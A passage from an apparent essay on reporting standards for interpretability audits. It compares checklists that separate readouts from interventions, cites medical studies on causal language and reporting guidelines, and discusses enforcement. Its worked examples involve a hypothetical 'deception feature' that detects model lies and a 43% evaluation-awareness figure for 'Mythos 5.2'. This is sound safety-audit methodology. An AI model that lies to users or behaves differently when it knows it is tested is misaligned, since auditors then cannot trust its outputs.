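If the answer in the fourth row is "no", the auditor has to run an intervention or weaken the claim. The last row would catch claims that generalise from a single set of prompts.

Kadu and colleagues' checklist has six items, and most of them guard against mistakes that look like discoveries:

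1. Declare which hypotheses are under consideration, and how the analysis summarises each component's output, before using the results to tune either choice.
2. Record the internal states that the patches produced, as well as the model's outputs.
3. Use the same range of interventions when comparing two patching designs.
4. Test a fitted model on new measurements before trusting its intervals, and don't report the rejection of a hypothesis as an effect size.
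5. Before claiming that a component's effect carries over when another component changes, patch both together and measure the numerical noise.
6. Allow for unequal variances and for measurements that share a source prompt, and choose suitable units of analysis, such as heads or prompts.

The researchers learned the third rule from their own data. In 105 of 185 runs, joint patching seemed to test at least one hypothesis less well than single-site patching, but the single-site patches had covered a wider range of values. When they collected the joint data again over a matching range, the count fell to 9.

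The fourth and sixth rules would have prevented another false alarm. A model fitted to single-site data detected an interaction in 26 of 31 runs on heads from the names circuit and in none of 28 control runs. But under five other ways of estimating the noise, it falsely detected interactions in 8 to 16 of the control runs.

### Where the checklists agree and conflict

All three ask researchers to say what they measured or which hypotheses they considered, what the evidence leaves open, and how far the result extends. They differ in how much work they require. A paper can meet Lin and Liu's fourth requirement without running any test, by naming a finding that would count against an assumption. Kadu and colleagues want researchers who claim that an effect carries over to run the experiment. An audit should follow the stricter rule for any claim that a release decision depends on.

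The checklists also conflict over wording. A paper that says a layer "encodes" deception, based on a probe, would pass Joshi and colleagues' form but break Lin and Liu's first requirement, because "encodes" can be read as either an observational or an interventional claim.

Joshi and colleagues' form has a second ambiguity. It counts activation patching as interventional but "interchange interventions" as counterfactual. An interchange intervention also copies activations from a run on another input, so two researchers could do the same experiment and tick different boxes. Their coding guide for published papers classifies one kind of interchange intervention as interventional. The form would avoid both disputes if it asked whether and how researchers altered the model during the run.

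None of the three covers derived attributions. Lin and Liu allow only "causal" or "associational", and no level on Joshi and colleagues' form describes an estimate of an intervention that nobody ran.

Lin and Liu don't explicitly require a matched control either, and neither do Joshi and colleagues. Eftekharizadeh does, and adds two rules about searching. Researchers should choose the layer before they see any results of intervening there, because trying layers until one works and then reporting that layer is a search. They should also run each finished method on the test data only once.

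### Sentences an audit could print

Together, these rules suggest four grades of sentence, illustrated below with the imaginary results from earlier. The first three examples are about feature 48113, and the fourth is about the hypothetical second feature, with an invented control added.

| Evidence | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Readout alone | "On 200 test prompts, feature 48113 identified lies with 91% accuracy, compared with 51% for always guessing 'lie'. The audit did not test whether the feature affects lying." |
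| Unchecked attribution | "A gradient calculation estimates that feature 48113 adds 0.37 logits to the preference for false answers. Nobody has checked this by intervening." |
| Intervention | "Steering along feature 48113 at strength 8 changed the share of false answers by 2 percentage points (95% interval −1 to 5) on these prompts." |
| Intervention that beat a matched control | "Steering along this feature raised the share of false answers by 40 points. Steering along ten similar features from the same layer, with edits of equal size, raised it by 6 on average. The difference is 34 points (95% interval 27 to 41)." |

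The third sentence should describe only what an edit did, even when the effect is large, because almost any big enough edit will disturb a model's answers. An auditor needs the fourth kind of evidence to write that the feature itself affects lying, and should add "when steered, on these prompts". Eftekharizadeh treats a matched control as necessary but not sufficient, because the experiment must also vary what the claim names and nothing else.

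The choice of control depends on where the direction came from. If researchers fitted it to labels, they can fit a control direction to scrambled labels. An SAE feature has no labels to scramble, so researchers have to compare it with other features that are similar in layer, firing strength and general importance to the model.

Under Eftekharizadeh's rule, a failed test supports only the wording "not established". For feature 48113, auditors could write "The audit did not establish that this feature affects lying", but not "This feature plays no part in lying".

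### What a summary has to keep

Most people who act on an audit will read a summary, and summaries often leave out qualifications. In *Causal language jumps and non-alignments between clinical practice guidelines and original studies*, Wang, Wei and Labrecque (2026) studied this problem in medicine, using 300 sentences from four sets of diabetes guidelines. They found that 114 sentences made causal statements, and 31 of these (27.2%) were more strongly causal than anything in the studies they cited.

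Of 83 recommendations, 29 needed stronger causal evidence than the surrounding sentences expressed. Some of these recommendations may still be justified, since several weak studies can together support a stronger conclusion than any of them alone, and the ratings could not capture that. But a reader who sees only the recommendation can't tell which ones are justified.

An audit's summary table can leave out the layer, the SAE's name and the training details, because anyone who needs them can look up the record. It has to keep five things:

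- whether anyone altered the model
- what the number measures, with its unit
- the result for the control, or for guessing
- the interval
- the kind of prompts

For feature 48113, "Deception feature: 91%" would become "Predicts lies on prompts about secrets: 91% (guessing: 51%). Change in lies when steered: +2 points, interval −1 to 5 (random direction: +1)."

If nobody intervened, the entry for the effect should read "not tested". Without it, readers will probably assume that the observational figure also measures the effect. Under this rule, the 43% figure for Mythos 5.2 would appear beside an entry showing whether anyone had measured the effect of suppressing the awareness.

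### What happened when medical journals restricted causal words

The simplest rule would be to ban causal verbs unless the researchers intervened. Some leading medical journals have similar rules. *JAMA* allows causal language only for randomised trials, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* doesn't allow it for observational studies, according to *Covariate selection strategies and estimands*, a review of 66 articles on risk factors. But authors still imply causation in other words. In the review, 59 of the articles used the term "risk factor", and some of these discussed risk factors as targets for intervention, which makes sense only if the factors are causes.

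*Causal and Associational Language in Observational Health Research* (Haber, Wieten and colleagues, 2022) is the largest study of the practice. It covers 1,170 non-randomised studies from 18 prominent journals. For each one, two reviewers independently rated how strongly the main sentence linking exposure to outcome implied causation, and a third made the final decision.

The most common linking word in the abstracts was "associate", which appeared in 45.7% of them. "Cause" was the main linking word in only nine abstracts. Yet the reviewers judged that just over half of the linking sentences moderately or strongly implied causation. When 47 reviewers rated "associate" by itself, 26 thought it carried at least some causal meaning. It was also the most common linking word in the randomised trials examined for comparison, so readers can't use it to tell observational studies from randomised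 trials.

Caution failed most clearly in the recommendations. About a third of the abstracts (400) recommended an action, and reviewers judged that 76% of these recommendations depended moderately or strongly on a causal relationship. In 44.5% of the 400, the recommendation implied causation more strongly than the sentence reporting the finding, while in only 15.3% it did so less strongly.

These ratings are subjective. The two independent reviewers gave a linking sentence the same score only 35% of the time, so other reviewers could arrive at different percentages. They agreed much more on recommendations, partly because many abstracts had none.

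In interpretability, replacing "encodes" with "is decodable from" is worth doing, but it won't stop an audit from giving causal advice. None of the three checklists asks authors to grade their recommendations separately from their findings. Audits need this rule because their readers want to know what to do. Advice to suppress feature 48113, for example, would need an intervention showing that suppressing it reduces lying.

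Haber and colleagues want authors to state the estimand and say openly whether it is causal. They advise against policing word choice. Joshi and colleagues' form also starts with the estimand, which is a good reason to prefer it to a list of approved verbs.

### Do reporting checklists change papers?

Medicine has had reporting checklists since the 1990s. The best known is CONSORT, which lists what a report of a randomised trial should contain. Researchers have tested several ways of getting authors to follow these checklists, including in trials that randomised manuscripts.

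*A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* found that asking authors to complete ARRIVE, a checklist for animal research, achieved very little. The journal *PLOS ONE* requested a completed checklist for about half of 1,689 submitted manuscripts. No manuscript in either group complied fully, though this was a very strict standard because assessors checked 108 items. Reporting improved on only one part of the checklist, animal husbandry, where details were adequate in 74.1% of papers with the request and 52.1% without it.

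Reminding peer reviewers of reporting guidelines did no better. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) reports two trials in which journals emailed reviewers a list of ten important items that authors often report badly. Among 243 published trial reports, authors adequately reported 69.3% of the items when reviewers got the email and 66.6% when they didn't. Among 178 published trial protocols, the figures were 46.1% and 45.6%. Both differences are compatible with no effect, and the first trial makes a gain of more than about eight percentage points unlikely.

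Earlier help might work better, but the evidence is weak. Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025), in *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, gave some authors a template with the checklist built in while they were still writing. Those authors completely reported 57% of the items, compared with 50% for the others. Only 37 of the 130 participants sent in a manuscript, so the interval for the difference is wide, from 5 points worse to 18 points better.

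Having somebody check manuscripts did improve reporting. Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, randomised 24 manuscripts at *BMJ Open*. For half of them, a researcher who knew the CONSORT reporting guideline well checked eight core items and sent the authors specific requests, such as to name the method used to generate the random sequence. After revision, these manuscripts adequately reported an average of 7.01 of the eight items, compared with 5.68 in the other group.

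Authors in both groups had already submitted a completed checklist, so the gain was in addition to any effect of the checklist itself. The trial was small and was run at one journal, and the researchers had to impute scores for six manuscripts that the journal rejected. Still, the interval for the adjusted difference of 1.43 items excludes zero (0.31 to 2.58). The check took an average of 87 minutes per manuscript.

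### Three objections

Some researchers treat interpretability as engineering, where a tool has to work but nobody needs to explain why it does. Lin and Liu reply that their rules apply only to papers that use causal vocabulary, so an engineering paper can avoid the rules by describing its results in other terms. This exemption is the weakest part of their proposal because it encourages what happened in medicine, where authors avoided causal words but still gave advice that assumed causation.

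Many engineering claims are already about interventions. "Turning this feature down halves the lie rate" is a causal claim, and an engineer should be willing to report a number and a control with it. Someone building a monitor doesn't need a causal claim, and can comply with the reporting rules by stating that nobody tested whether the monitored feature affects behaviour.

Others think that formal disclosure is premature in such a young field. Lin and Liu answer that they impose no particular causal framework and ask authors only to state what their own interventions already assume. This answer is only partly convincing, because coders in Lin and Liu's audit often disagreed about whether a paper had disclosed its assumptions, and conference reviewers would probably disagree too.

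Kadu and colleagues' analysis of what an experiment can't detect also depends on choosing hypotheses in advance and summarising each component's output as a single number. Few papers could do such an analysis well today. But papers can already be asked to report whether anyone altered the model, what changed in the output, and what happened in the control. Joshi and colleagues stress that their form is not meant to discourage exploratory work, and an exploratory paper could report these things in a sentence or two.

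The best-supported objection to checklists is that they become boilerplate. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* examined 250 animal studies from 2018. Eighteen reported that they complied with ARRIVE, but none came close to full compliance. Three papers included a checklist, and the claims in it didn't always match the paper. Some important information on animal welfare was missing or marked "not relevant".

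Lin and Liu expect some stated assumptions to be perfunctory and want reviewers to distinguish them from substantive ones. However, their templates for methods sections, which will save authors time, could easily lead to the same paragraph in every paper. Requests for numbers are harder to satisfy with boilerplate such as "We assume that patching activates no parallel pathway," which fits any patching paper. If a paper reports a control result of 0.01 on 200 named prompts, for example, a reader can try to reproduce it.

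### Who could enforce the rules

Lin and Liu address their protocol to the main machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, and suggest adding it to the checklists that authors already submit. The trials in medicine suggest that new checklist items will do little unless somebody checks the answers. More hopefully, *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches* cites a finding that reporting improved at ten *Nature* journals that made a checklist mandatory, compared with other journals. But the journals may also have differed in how closely editors read the checklists.

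Checking 1,000 interpretability papers at 87 minutes each would take 1,450 hours. A conference might be able to check only accepted papers, or only those that make safety claims. Language models could do a first pass, but models given the same coding guide labeled causal wording so differently that a person would have to make the decision. Audit reports are much easier to check, because a developer publishes only a few a year and an hour and a half is very little time compared with the audit itself.

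Organisations that host datasets can enforce the rules most easily, because their software can reject any upload that doesn't state an evidence type, though it can't detect a wrong one. Hosts also decide what visitors see first, so Neuronpedia could show "not tested" beside every feature that has a label but no measured effect.

Outside evaluators such as METR have the most influence over the wording of audits. In a published review, they can refuse to count a readout as evidence about a model's motives if no intervention has tested it. Their power is limited because they depend on developers for access, but a developer who wants a favourable review has a strong reason to run the intervention.

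It is unclear whether any code or regulation for AI audits requires auditors to separate readouts from interventions. Lin and Liu cite none. A general duty to report evidence accurately would not be enough, because every number in a misleading summary can be accurate. A code would need a specific clause, such as "For each finding about a model's internals, state whether anyone altered the model during the run, and give the result of the control." A second clause should require the same information for any recommendation that relies on the finding.
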